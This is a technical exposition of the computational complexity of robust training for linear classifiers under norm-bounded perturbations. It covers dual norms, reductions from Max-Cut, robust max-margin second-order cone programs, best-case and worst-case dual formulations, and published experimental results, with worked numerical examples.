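# Computational hardness of robust training for linear classifiers, and reductions from Max-Cut

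## Background: linear classifiers, bounded perturbations and NP-hardness

Robust training, or adversarial training, fits a classifier to data that an adversary may alter within a fixed bound. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the adversary may move each training example anywhere inside a small ball around it and the learner minimises the resulting worst-case loss. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the unaltered examples. Interest in robust training comes mostly from neural networks, because small, deliberate changes to an input can fool them. Linear classifiers are simple enough that one can often prove how much computation robust training needs.

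### Linear classifiers, margins and losses

A linear classifier for points in d-dimensional space is a weight vector w. It gives a point x the label +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if w·x is negative. The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i), where each label y_i is +1 or −1. The score of example i is the product y_i w·x_i, which is positive exactly when w labels the example correctly. If X is the matrix whose rows are y_i x_i, then Xw lists all the scores. Many textbooks add an intercept b to w·x. The classifiers below omit it because appending a constant coordinate 1 to every x has much the same effect, provided the adversary cannot perturb that coordinate.

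The points with w·x = 0 form the decision boundary, a flat surface through the origin. The margin is the distance from this boundary to the nearest training example. A point x lies at Euclidean distance |w·x| / ‖w‖₂ from the boundary, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. Doubling w doubles every score without moving the boundary, so it is convenient to fix the scale by requiring every score to be at least 1. The margin is then at least 1/‖w‖₂, so a shorter w guarantees a wider margin. The margin matters for robustness because, as *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) explains, it is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes w misclassify some training example.

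For some datasets, no w gives every example a positive score, so the learner needs a loss function to measure errors. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its total is the number of mistakes. It is a step function, and small changes to w usually leave it unchanged, which gives an algorithm very little information about how to improve w. *Optimization for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Hazan (2019), gives the common remedy of replacing it with a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y w·x}, where y w·x is the example's score. The hinge loss is 0 for a score of 1 or more, 0.6 for a score of 0.4 even though the label is right, and 2 for a score of −1. It is never below the 0-1 loss.

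A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function over a convex set is also a global one, so an algorithm that makes local improvements cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Standard methods solve a wide range of convex programs to any chosen precision in reasonable time, provided the algorithm can evaluate the function and tell whether a given point satisfies the constraints. Hazan makes this condition explicit by giving the algorithm an oracle, a subroutine that answers such queries. A convex program can still be intractable if answering these queries requires a hard search.

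### Bounded perturbations and the dual norm

A norm-bounded perturbation of x is a vector δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, where r is the perturbation radius. Most of the literature uses the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so the allowed perturbations form a ball of radius r. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so the allowed perturbations form a cube with sides of length 2r. For an image, an ℓ∞ bound allows every pixel to change at once, but none by more than r.

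Adding δ to x changes w·x by w·δ. The quantity to know is therefore the largest w·δ that a perturbation of size 1 can produce, and this is the dual norm of w:

‖w‖∗ = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

The largest change that a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r can make to the linear score w·x is r‖w‖∗, where the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines the dual norm with |w·δ| in place of w·δ, which gives the same value because δ and −δ have the same norm.

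For w = (3, −4), the δ with ℓ2 norm at most 1 that maximizes w·δ points along w. This gives δ = (0.6, −0.8) and w·δ = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is the ℓ2 norm of w because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. If δ instead has ℓ∞ norm at most 1, each coordinate can independently take any value between −1 and 1, so the adversary matches the sign of each weight. This gives δ = (1, −1) and w·δ = 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w.

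For w = (3, −4), the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is 5 under ℓ2 perturbations and 7 under ℓ∞ perturbations, and this difference can change the predicted label. Let x = (2, 0) with label +1, so that the score is 6, and let r = 1. The worst ℓ2 perturbation moves x to (1.4, 0.8), where the score is 6 − 5 = 1 and the predicted label is still +1. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves x to (1, 1), where the score is 6 − 7 = −1 and the predicted label becomes −1. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) gives the general rule that an attack within the ball exists exactly when r‖w‖∗ ≥ |w·x|, where equality means the point lands on the boundary. The distance from x to the boundary, measured in the adversary's norm, is therefore |w·x| / ‖w‖∗, which is 1.2 under ℓ2 and about 0.86 under ℓ∞ for this x. If every score is at least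 1, the margin in that norm is at least 1/‖w‖∗.

In both cases, a one-line calculation gives the worst perturbation because the adversary maximises a linear function over a simple set. If the function is nonlinear, finding the worst perturbation can be intractable.

### NP-hardness, and what a proof of it must do

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. Trying every pattern of n signs takes more than polynomial time, since there are 2^n patterns, or about 10^30 when n is 100. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every question in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this, so hardness results rely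 on the assumption that P ≠ NP. They also concern the worst input, so NP-hardness does not mean that a particular dataset is difficult.

Max-Cut is the NP-hard problem of finding M(G), the size of the largest cut in a graph G. A cut splits the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. In the triangle graph, which has three vertices and an edge between each pair, putting one vertex in one group and two in the other cuts 2 edges. Cutting all 3 is impossible because two vertices must share a group, and the edge between them stays uncut. So M(G) = 2.

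To show that a new problem B is hard, one reduces a known hard problem A to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time method for solving A that may use a supposed algorithm for B. The simplest kind translates an instance of A into one instance of B, whose answer gives the answer to the original instance. A reduction may also call the algorithm for B polynomially many times, choosing each input based on earlier answers. For example, an algorithm that decides whether a graph has a cut of at least k edges can be used to find M(G), the size of the largest cut. Each call halves the range of possible values, so ten calls are enough for a graph with 1,000 edges. For a triangle, the algorithm answers yes for k = 2 and no for k = 3, so M(G) = 2.

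A proof that B is hard by reduction from Max-Cut has to start from an arbitrary graph G, construct an input to B from it in polynomial time, and recover M(G) from the output. For robust training, that means building the training data from the graph. Finding a Max-Cut problem inside B is not enough, because the instances that appear there might all be easy. For example, B could be easy if the graphs were always bipartite. A graph is bipartite if some cut contains every edge, and O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, points out that a simple greedy algorithm finds that cut. A proof that begins with training data and finds a cut problem in the solution therefore still has to show that every graph can arise in this way.

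Finding an approximate answer can also be NP-hard. An algorithm has relative error ε if it returns at least (1 − ε) times the optimum for a maximization problem, or at most (1 + ε) times the optimum for a minimization problem. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (Wang and Pilanci, 2023), which claims Max-Cut hardness for training a small neural network, uses the minimization definition for the training problem and the maximization definition for its dual. For Max-Cut, a simple approximation is to assign each vertex to a side by a fair coin flip. This cuts each edge with probability 1/2, so on a triangle it cuts 1.5 edges on average, while the optimum is 2, which gives an average relative error of 1/4.

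Approximating Max-Cut to within a very small error is as hard as solving it exactly. Cut sizes are whole numbers, so if M(G) is the size of the largest cut and ε is below 1/M(G), any cut of size at least (1 − ε)M(G) must be a largest cut. This threshold for ε shrinks as graphs grow. Proving that approximation is hard for one fixed ε across all graphs takes much deeper theorems, which exist for Max-Cut.

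### Cuts as quadratic forms

Robust training involves vectors and norms, and Max-Cut involves graphs. What connects them is a matrix, the graph Laplacian L. Its diagonal entries are the vertex degrees (the number of edges at each vertex), and its entry in position (i, j) is −1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 otherwise. For the triangle the rows are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). For any vector v with one number per vertex,

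v'Lv = the sum over edges (i, j) of (v_i − v_j)².

This follows because each square expands to v_i² + v_j² − 2v_i v_j. The squared terms add up to the contribution of L's diagonal entries, and the cross terms add up to the contribution of its off-diagonal entries.

A vector s in {−1, 1}^V can represent a cut, with the sign of each entry showing which group that vertex is in. An edge inside a group contributes 0 to s'Ls and an edge across the cut contributes (±2)² = 4, so s'Ls is four times the size of the cut. With a vector z in {0, 1}^V, each cut edge contributes 1, so z'Lz is the size of the cut. On the triangle, s = (1, 1, −1) and z = (1, 1, 0) both represent the cut of 2 edges that separates the third vertex from the other two. The first gives Ls = (2, 2, −4) and s'Ls = 8, and the second gives z'Lz = 2.

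The substitution s = 2z − 1 converts between the two encodings without introducing linear terms, because each row of L sums to zero. With a general symmetric matrix, linear terms do appear, and Wang and Pilanci absorb them by adding one more sign variable. Hazan writes Max-Cut with the negative adjacency matrix A, which has −1 for each edge and zeros elsewhere, but the printed formula has a wrong sign and a minimum where it needs a maximum. The correct objective is to maximise (s'As + 2|E|)/4, where |E| is the number of edges. On the triangle with s = (1, 1, −1), this gives (2 + 6)/4 = 2.

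A convex function on a cube is largest at a corner, so an adversary maximizing a convex objective over the cube only needs to choose a sign for each coordinate. To prove this, we start at any point of the cube. If we fix all its coordinates except one, the function is convex on an interval, so moving the free coordinate to the end with the larger value does not decrease the function. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leads to a corner where the function is at least as large as at the starting point.

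The form v'Lv is convex because it is a sum of squares of linear functions, so the argument applies. Its maximum is M(G) over the cube [0, 1]^V and 4M(G) over [−1, 1]^V. On the triangle, the point (1, 0.5, 0) has value 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, and changing the middle coordinate to 0 or 1 raises this to 2. Hazan instead reaches a corner by random rounding, which does not need convexity. Each coordinate v_i in [−1, 1] independently becomes +1 with probability (1 + v_i)/2 and −1 otherwise. Because A has zeros on its diagonal, rounding does not change the expected value of the quadratic form of A, so some corner does at least as well as v.

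Convexity makes a function easier to minimise but can leave it hard to maximise. The difficulty of maximising also depends on the shape of the constraint set. If an adversary maximises δ'Lδ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r, the maximum is 4r²M(G), so computing it solves Max-Cut. Under ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r, the maximum is r² times the largest eigenvalue of L, which standard linear algebra methods find quickly. For the triangle with r = 1, the two maxima are 8 and 3.

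Robust linear training is easy when each example has its own perturbation and the loss is convex. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) minimises a worst-case loss in this setting with linear and second-order cone programming, two standard kinds of convex program. The difficulty is less clear when one perturbation acts on many examples at once, or when the constraint of the dual program, which assigns a multiplier to each example, includes a worst case. Either change can leave the adversary maximising a convex quadratic over a cube. To tell whether a given version is easy or hard, one has to work out what the adversary maximises and over which set. Proving hardness also requires showing that an arbitrary graph can be encoded in the training data.

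## Formulating robust training when each example is perturbed separately

With separate perturbations, the adversary picks a vector δ_i for each example, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ r, and the choice for one example puts no restriction on the others. The learner picks w first and the adversary responds, so training is the problem

minimise over w: Σ_i max { ℓ(y_i w·(x_i + δ_i)) : ‖δ_i‖ ≤ r }.

Here ℓ is a loss that never increases as the score s grows, such as the hinge loss or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)). Each δ_i appears in only one term of the sum, so the adversary can maximise each term separately.

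### The inner maximum

Because ℓ never increases with the score, the adversary maximises the loss by making the score as small as possible. The score is y_i w·x_i + y_i w·δ_i, and the adversary controls only the second part. A perturbation can change w·x_i by at most r‖w‖∗ in either direction, so for either label the worst-case score is

y_i w·x_i − r‖w‖∗.

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives the perturbation that attains this score for the hinge and logistic losses and for any norm. The perturbation is δ_i = −r y_i v, where v is a vector of norm 1 with w·v = ‖w‖∗. It depends on the example only through its label, so the adversary can shift all the positive examples by one vector and all the negative ones by its opposite.

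Substituting the worst-case score removes the maximum over perturbations, so the problem is to minimise Σ_i ℓ(y_i w·x_i − r‖w‖∗) over w. If ℓ is convex, this sum is convex in w, because the loss is convex in w for any fixed perturbations and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Convexity alone would not make training easy, but the closed form also lets an algorithm evaluate the objective with one dual norm and n inner products. The closed form still holds for the 0-1 loss, but the objective is not convex.

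### Robust max-margin training

Suppose some w gives every example a positive worst-case score. Scaling w up then makes all these scores at least 1, and robust max-margin training looks for the shortest w that achieves this:

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to y_i w·x_i − r‖w‖∗ ≥ 1 for every i.

*Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) studies this program for ℓ2 perturbations and also lets the radius differ between examples.

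A second-order cone program minimises a linear function under constraints that keep the Euclidean length of one linear function below another linear function. Robust max-margin training has this form for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. In both cases one minimises a new variable t subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ t. For an ℓ2 ball, the remaining constraints are r‖w‖₂ ≤ y_i w·x_i − 1, which are second-order cone constraints. For an ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the sum of the |w_j|, so one adds variables u_j with −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j and requires y_i w·x_i − r Σ_j u_j ≥ 1. These constraints are linear, which a second-order cone program allows.

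In the ℓ∞ case, only the objective ‖w‖₂ is nonlinear. If the learner minimises ‖w‖₁ instead, the objective becomes Σ_j u_j and the program is linear, although it may select a different classifier. With an ℓ2 ball, this change doesn't make the program linear, because ‖w‖₂ is still in the constraints.

A robust classifier exists exactly when some linear classifier has a margin greater than r, measured in the adversary's norm. Suppose w satisfies the robust constraints, and let u = w/(1 + r‖w‖∗). Then u gives every unaltered example a score of at least 1, and r‖u‖∗ = r‖w‖∗/(1 + r‖w‖∗) < 1, so the margin of u is at least 1/‖u‖∗ > r. Conversely, suppose a classifier has a margin greater than r, and rescale it to a u that gives every unaltered example a score of at least 1 and has r‖u‖∗ < 1. Then w = u/(1 − r‖u‖∗) has scores of at least 1/(1 − r‖u‖∗), and the adversary can lower them by at most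 r‖u‖∗/(1 − r‖u‖∗), which leaves at least 1.

Finding the classifier that withstands the largest perturbation radius is therefore the same as minimising ‖w‖∗ subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1. Faghri and colleagues state this equivalence for every norm and credit it to earlier work in robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and others. This version of the problem does not require a value for r, but it applies only to separable data.

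When every example has the same ℓ2 perturbation radius r, the objective and the dual norm are both ‖w‖₂, so rescaling the shortest u gives the shortest robust w. Salehi and Hassibi prove that if w_M is the ordinary max-margin solution, the robust one is w_M/(1 − r‖w_M‖₂). Both solutions point in the same direction, so they assign the same label to every point. Robust max-margin training can therefore change the classifier only if the radii differ between examples or the adversary uses another norm. Salehi and Hassibi also ran a simulation with 100 examples in 40 dimensions, in which they perturbed 40% of the examples and averaged over 20 trials. The ordinary and robust classifiers behaved alike for small radii, and the robust one generalised better for large radii.

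A two-point example shows the effect of another norm. Let (2, 1) have label +1 and (−2, −1) have label −1, and let the adversary use an ℓ∞ ball with r = 0.5. Without an adversary, both points give the constraint 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest w that satisfies it is (0.4, 0.2), with length 0.447. With the adversary, the constraint becomes 2w₁ + w₂ − 0.5(|w₁| + |w₂|) ≥ 1. For non-negative weights this is 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is (0.6, 0.2), with length 0.632. Allowing negative weights doesn't give a shorter one.

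The margin 1/‖w‖₂ that the constraints guarantee falls from 2.236 to 1.581, but the two values are distances to different points. For the robust w, 1.581 is the distance from the boundary to the perturbed example (1.5, 0.5), while the original example is 2.214 from the same boundary.

| Classifier | Distance to the original example | Distance to the example after the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
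| Ordinary, w = (0.4, 0.2) | 2.236 | 1.565 |
| Robust, w = (0.6, 0.2) | 2.214 | 1.581 |

Robust training therefore lowers the margin on the original data by 0.022 and raises the margin on the perturbed data by 0.016. It does this by relying less on the second coordinate, which is smaller and which the adversary can halve.

### Swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum

In the problem so far, the learner chooses w first and the adversary responds. In the opposite order, the adversary first chooses all the perturbations, and the learner then runs ordinary max-margin training on the perturbed data. The value of this max-min problem is the largest ‖w‖₂ that the adversary can force. It cannot exceed the min-max value, because a w that satisfies the constraints for every perturbation also satisfies them for the chosen ones. In many games the max-min value is strictly smaller, but an argument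 about distances proves that the two values are equal here.

Let z_i = y_i(x_i + δ_i), so the perturbed example has score w·z_i. As δ_i varies, z_i covers a ball C_i of radius r around y_i x_i. Let K be the set of all weighted averages of points in C_1, …, C_n, and let p be the point of K closest to the origin in Euclidean distance. Suppose first that p is not the origin.

The vector w* = p/‖p‖₂² satisfies w*·z ≥ 1 for every z in K. If some z in K had p·z < ‖p‖₂², then a point a short way from p towards z would lie in K and be closer to the origin than p, which contradicts the choice of p. Therefore w* satisfies all the robust constraints. Its length is 1/‖p‖₂, so the min-max value is at most 1/‖p‖₂.

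To bound the max-min value from below, we can write p as a weighted average Σ_i μ_i z_i, with one point z_i from each ball, weights μ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i μ_i = 1. One point per ball is enough because each ball is convex, so any weighted average of its points is also in the ball. Suppose the adversary commits to the perturbations that produce these z_i. Any w with w·z_i ≥ 1 for every i also has w·p ≥ 1, so ‖w‖₂ ≥ 1/‖p‖₂. The max-min value is therefore at least 1/‖p‖₂. Since it cannot exceed the min-max value, both equal 1/‖p‖₂.

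If the origin lies in K, the same averaging would require w·0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. So no w satisfies the constraints in either order, and both values are infinite.

The proof requires that the adversary can choose the points z_1, …, z_n together, each from its own ball. Separate perturbations allow this, but a joint perturbation, where one choice moves many examples, may not.

In the two-point example, C_1 and C_2 are the same square, with first coordinate between 1.5 and 2.5 and second coordinate between 0.5 and 1.5. Its closest point to the origin is the corner p = (1.5, 0.5), so w* = (1.5, 0.5)/2.5 = (0.6, 0.2), as before. Once r reaches 1, the square meets the horizontal axis, so p becomes (2 − r, 0) and the robust classifier gives the second coordinate zero weight. At r = 2 the square reaches the origin and no robust classifier exists.

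### The best-case dual

Fix the perturbations for a moment and consider the learner's program: minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to w·z_i ≥ 1. To derive its dual, give each constraint a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, which charges the learner for falling short of 1. The resulting function is

‖w‖₂ + Σ_i λ_i(1 − w·z_i) = Σ_i λ_i + ‖w‖₂ − w·(Σ_i λ_i z_i).

If the vector Σ_i λ_i z_i has length at most 1, then ‖w‖₂ is at least w·(Σ_i λ_i z_i), so the Lagrangian's minimum over w is Σ_i λ_i, attained at w = 0. If the vector is longer than 1, moving w along it makes the Lagrangian arbitrarily negative. The dual therefore maximises Σ_i λ_i subject to ‖Σ_i λ_i z_i‖₂ ≤ 1.

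The adversary wants the learner's minimum to be as large as possible, so it chooses the perturbations that make the dual maximum as large as possible. This gives the best-case dual:

maximise Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0 and ‖δ_i‖ ≤ r, subject to ‖Σ_i λ_i y_i(x_i + δ_i)‖₂ ≤ 1.

Here the norm constraint must hold for some allowed choice of the δ_i. Requiring it for every allowed choice gives a different program, the worst-case dual.

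The best-case dual has the same value as robust max-margin training. For any feasible λ and δ, the robust solution w* has w*·z_i ≥ 1, so Σ_i λ_i ≤ w*·(Σ_i λ_i z_i) ≤ ‖w*‖₂. The choice λ_i = μ_i/‖p‖₂, with the z_i from the proof above, reaches this bound because the weighted sum is p/‖p‖₂, which has length 1, and the multipliers add up to 1/‖p‖₂. If the origin lies in K, the multipliers can grow without limit, and the dual value is infinite too. In the two-point example, both perturbed examples become z = (1.5, 0.5), with length 1.581. The largest possible sum of the multipliers is then 1/1.581 = 0.632, which is the length of the robust w.

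As written, the best-case dual is not convex, because it multiplies the unknown λ_i by the unknown δ_i. A single example on a line shows the problem. Let x = 2 with label +1 and r = 1, so that the constraint is |λ(2 + δ)| ≤ 1. The pairs (λ, δ) = (1, −1) and (1/3, 1) are both feasible, but their midpoint (2/3, 0) gives 4/3 and is not. The remedy is to replace each product by a new variable v_i = λ_i δ_i:

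maximise Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0 and ‖v_i‖ ≤ rλ_i, subject to ‖Σ_i y_i(λ_i x_i + v_i)‖₂ ≤ 1.

Every unknown now enters linearly or inside a norm, so this program is convex. On the line, the two pairs become (λ, v) = (1, −1) and (1/3, 1/3), and their midpoint (2/3, −1/3) is feasible because 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. The substitution gives an equivalent problem because we can recover the perturbations. If λ_i > 0, then δ_i = v_i/λ_i, and if λ_i = 0, then v_i = 0 and δ_i has no effect on the constraint.

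Equal radii allow a further simplification. Only the sum V = Σ_i y_i v_i enters the constraint, and V can be any vector with ‖V‖ ≤ r Σ_i λ_i. The program then has n + d unknowns:

maximise Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0 and V, subject to ‖X'λ + V‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖V‖ ≤ r Σ_i λ_i.

This is also a second-order cone program for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. Its solution gives the classifier, since w* = (Σ_i λ_i)(X'λ + V) at the optimum. In the two-point example, X'λ + V is 0.632 × (1.5, 0.5) = (0.949, 0.316), and multiplying by Σ_i λ_i = 0.632 gives w* = (0.6, 0.2).

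Gorissen, Blanc and colleagues (2014) use a convex reformulation of this kind to solve robust linear programs through the dual and construct the primal solution from the dual one. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) applies the same technique to decisions under uncertain probabilities, recovering the primal solution from the multipliers of the dual's equality constraints.

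### "Primal worst equals dual best"

The equality between robust training and its best-case dual is a case of a general principle that Beck and Ben-Tal (2009), in *Duality in robust optimization*, call "primal worst equals dual best". For a convex program with uncertain data, they compare minimising the primal under the worst data with maximising the ordinary dual under the best data. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) describes the two as a min-max and a max-min problem.

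Beck and Ben-Tal interpret the principle through the example of a manufacturer who plans production and a merchant who offers to buy the manufacturer's resources. A manufacturer who plans for the worst case puts a low value on the resources, so the merchant can buy them cheaply.

Their theorem shows that the dual-best value never exceeds the value of the robust problem's own dual. (The sentence introducing the theorem reverses this inequality, but the theorem and its proof are correct.) The two values are equal if the objective and constraints are concave in the uncertain data, each uncertain parameter appears in only one constraint, and the uncertainty sets are convex and compact. Both also equal the value of the robust problem itself if, in addition, that problem is bounded below and some point satisfies its constraints strictly (the Slater condition).

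Robust max-margin training meets all these conditions. The constraint 1 − y_i w·(x_i + δ_i) ≤ 0 is linear in δ_i and therefore concave, and each δ_i appears in only one constraint and ranges over a ball. The objective ‖w‖₂ is bounded below by 0. If a robust w exists, 2w has worst-case scores of at least 2, so it satisfies the constraints strictly.

Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the principle to unbounded uncertainty sets. They show that, under mild conditions, polynomial-size convex programs can replace both the worst-case primal and the best-case dual. For the dual, they use the same technique of replacing a product with a new variable.

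A regression example from Beck and Ben-Tal shows how the equality can fail. The learner chooses a number x to minimise |Ax + 2|, and the adversary chooses A between 1 and 3 to maximise it. If the learner moves first, the best choice is x = −1, and the largest error the adversary can cause is 1. If the adversary moves first, the learner chooses x = −2/A and the error is 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee equality here because |Ax + 2| is convex in A, not concave.

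### Data that no robust classifier separates

When no w gives every example a positive worst-case score, the learner can use the hinge loss and a constant C > 0 that sets the price of errors:

minimise ‖w‖₂ + C Σ_i max{0, 1 − y_i w·x_i + r‖w‖∗}.

This is a robust support vector machine with separate perturbations. The two orders give the same value, even though the hinge loss is convex in δ_i just as the absolute value is convex in A, because the hinge loss has only one sloping side. The learner can introduce an error variable ξ_i ≥ 0 and require ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i w·(x_i + δ_i). This constraint is linear in δ_i, and no other constraint contains δ_i. In the regression example, by contrast, an error variable t must satisfy both t ≥ Ax + 2 and t ≥ −Ax − 2. To force an error of 1 while moving first, the adversary would need A = 1 in one inequality and A = 3 in the other, but both contain the same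 A.

The best-case dual for the hinge loss is the same as before except that each multiplier has an upper limit, λ_i ≤ C. To check this, consider the function

‖w‖₂ + Σ_i λ_i − w·Σ_i y_i(λ_i x_i + v_i)

for 0 ≤ λ_i ≤ C and ‖v_i‖ ≤ rλ_i. It is convex in w and linear in (λ, v), and the set of allowed (λ, v) is convex and compact, so the standard minimax theorem lets the minimum and maximum change places. For fixed w, the best v_i adds rλ_i‖w‖∗. The best λ_i is then C if 1 − y_i w·x_i + r‖w‖∗ is positive and 0 otherwise, which gives the robust hinge objective exactly. Minimising over w first gives the dual with the limit C.

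The limit C affects the classifier's behaviour because hard constraints require every example to withstand the attack, whereas a sum of losses lets the learner do worse on one example to score higher on the others. Faghri and colleagues use this trade-off to show that minimising the average worst-case loss does not necessarily find the classifier that withstands perturbations of the largest radius.

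### Training algorithms and results on data

A cone solver can solve these programs directly, but most practitioners train with gradient steps. Maurya and colleagues compute the worst perturbation of each example for the current w, evaluate the gradient on the perturbed data, and take a step. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, this gradient is a subgradient of the convex robust objective, which can replace the gradient where the objective is not differentiable. Alternating between perturbing the examples and updating w is then ordinary convex minimisation.

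Salehi and Hassibi analyse gradient descent on the robust loss with ℓ2 perturbations, for losses such as the logistic loss. If a robust max-margin classifier exists and the steps are small enough, then for almost every dataset the length of w grows without limit while its direction converges to that of the robust max-margin classifier. The direction converges only logarithmically in the number of steps, so a cone program is better for finding it exactly.

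The training algorithm can also provide robustness without an adversary in the loss. Faghri and colleagues show that, on separable data with the exponential loss, gradient descent converges in direction to a classifier that withstands perturbations of the largest possible ℓ2 radius. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry at each step, does the same for ℓ∞. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, does the same for ℓ1. In the two-point example, the gradient is always proportional to (2, 1), so coordinate descent started at zero changes only the first weight and ends with the direction (1, 0), which withstands all ℓ∞ perturbations of radius below 2.

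Maurya and colleagues tested their exact perturbations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using 1,000 features per image. They compared training with no perturbation, with random perturbations and with the worst ones:

| Loss | Norm | Accuracy, no perturbation | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | ℓ2 | 47.89% | 46.66% | 52.31% |
| Hinge | ℓ∞ | 47.89% | 49.59% | 52% |
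| Logistic | ℓ2 | 49.80% | 48.13% | 56.75% |
| Logistic | ℓ∞ | 49.80% | 45.46% | 55.34% |

Training on the worst perturbations raised accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points over ordinary training, while random perturbations lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The paper aims to improve generalisation to shifted data and doesn't present these figures as accuracy under attack, so they are evidence more about generalisation than about robustness.

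Bertolace and colleagues tested a linear program on data under attack. The program minimises the average of max{0, 2 − y_i w·x_i/r} subject to ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. Under this constraint, an ℓ∞ adversary can lower a score s = y_i w·x_i by at most r. The program is a cautious form of the robust hinge loss because it always subtracts the full r, applying the hinge loss to (s − r)/r, and 1 − (s − r)/r equals 2 − s/r. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they report that this classifier outperformed all the other methods at telling aeroplanes from dogs under attack. On handwritten digits, it did better than the other adversarial training methods at separating 3 from 8, but a competing method was slightly better at separating 0 from 1 under stronger attacks.

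Bertolace and colleagues also measured how well the classifiers withstand random perturbations, and the results depend on the dataset. For aeroplanes versus dogs, the robust classifier scored 83.01% at r = 0.05, compared with 68.73% for ordinary training. For 3 versus 8, it scored 95.96% compared with 96.74% at the same radius, and 85.99% compared with 96.64% at r = 0.20. The researchers call the two methods comparable on this measure. That is hard to accept for the last pair of scores, where training for the worst perturbation evidently lowered accuracy under random ones.

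The worst-case objective can also change with the adversary's budget. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) lets the adversary shift the whole data distribution by a bounded amount and minimises the probability of error. When the bound is small enough, this again gives the max-margin classifier. In general, however, the objective for a linear classifier uses a ramp loss, which is a hinge loss capped at a maximum value and is not convex.

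### Why this version is not NP-hard

Robust max-margin training with separate ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations can be solved in polynomial time, so it is not NP-hard unless P = NP. For an ℓ∞ ball, minimising ‖w‖₂² instead of ‖w‖₂ gives the same solution and makes the problem a convex quadratic program with linear constraints, which known algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time when the data are rational. For an ℓ2 ball with equal radii, the solution is a rescaled solution of ordinary max-margin training, which is also a convex quadratic program. With unequal ℓ2 radii, or with the hinge loss, interior-point methods for cone programs reach any fixed relative error in polynomial time, which also rules out hardness of approximation.

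Robust programs with simple uncertainty sets have long been known to be tractable. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) laid the foundations with ellipsoidal sets, which include the ℓ2 ball. The tractability argument requires computing the dual norm quickly, which may not be possible for an unusual perturbation norm. With the usual norms, a valid hardness proof has to be about a different problem, such as one with a joint perturbation, a non-convex loss, or a worst case inside the constraint of the dual.

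## Writing the dual program with a worst case inside its constraint

Robust training puts the worst case into the primal program, and its dual is then the best-case dual. One can also start from the ordinary max-margin dual and require its norm constraint to hold for every allowed perturbation. This gives the worst-case dual:

maximise Σ_i λ_i over λ ≥ 0, subject to ‖Σ_i λ_i y_i(x_i + δ_i)‖₂ ≤ 1 for all δ_i with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ r.

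Beck and Ben-Tal point out that, for linear programs, the dual of the robust problem is not the same as the robust version of the dual. Perturbations enlarge the set of feasible multipliers in the first, the best-case dual, because one favourable perturbation is enough to satisfy the constraint, but they shrink it in the second, the worst-case dual. The value of the worst-case dual is therefore at most that of ordinary max-margin training, which is at most that of robust training.

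### Additive perturbations

For a single example x labelled +1, the constraint is λ‖x + δ‖₂ ≤ 1. If it need only hold for some δ, the largest λ is 1/min‖x + δ‖₂, which is the value of robust training. If it must hold for every δ, the largest λ is 1/max‖x + δ‖₂.

The earlier two-point example with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 behaves like a single example because both y_i x_i equal (2, 1). The farthest point from the origin that a perturbation can reach is (2.5, 1.5), at distance 2.915. The worst-case dual therefore has the value 1/2.915 = 0.343, compared with 0.447 for ordinary training and 0.632 for robust training. The weight vector of length 0.343 that gives this farthest point a score of 1 is (0.294, 0.176). It gives the unaltered example a score of 0.765, below the 1 that ordinary training requires, and the worst perturbation lowers the score to 0.529.

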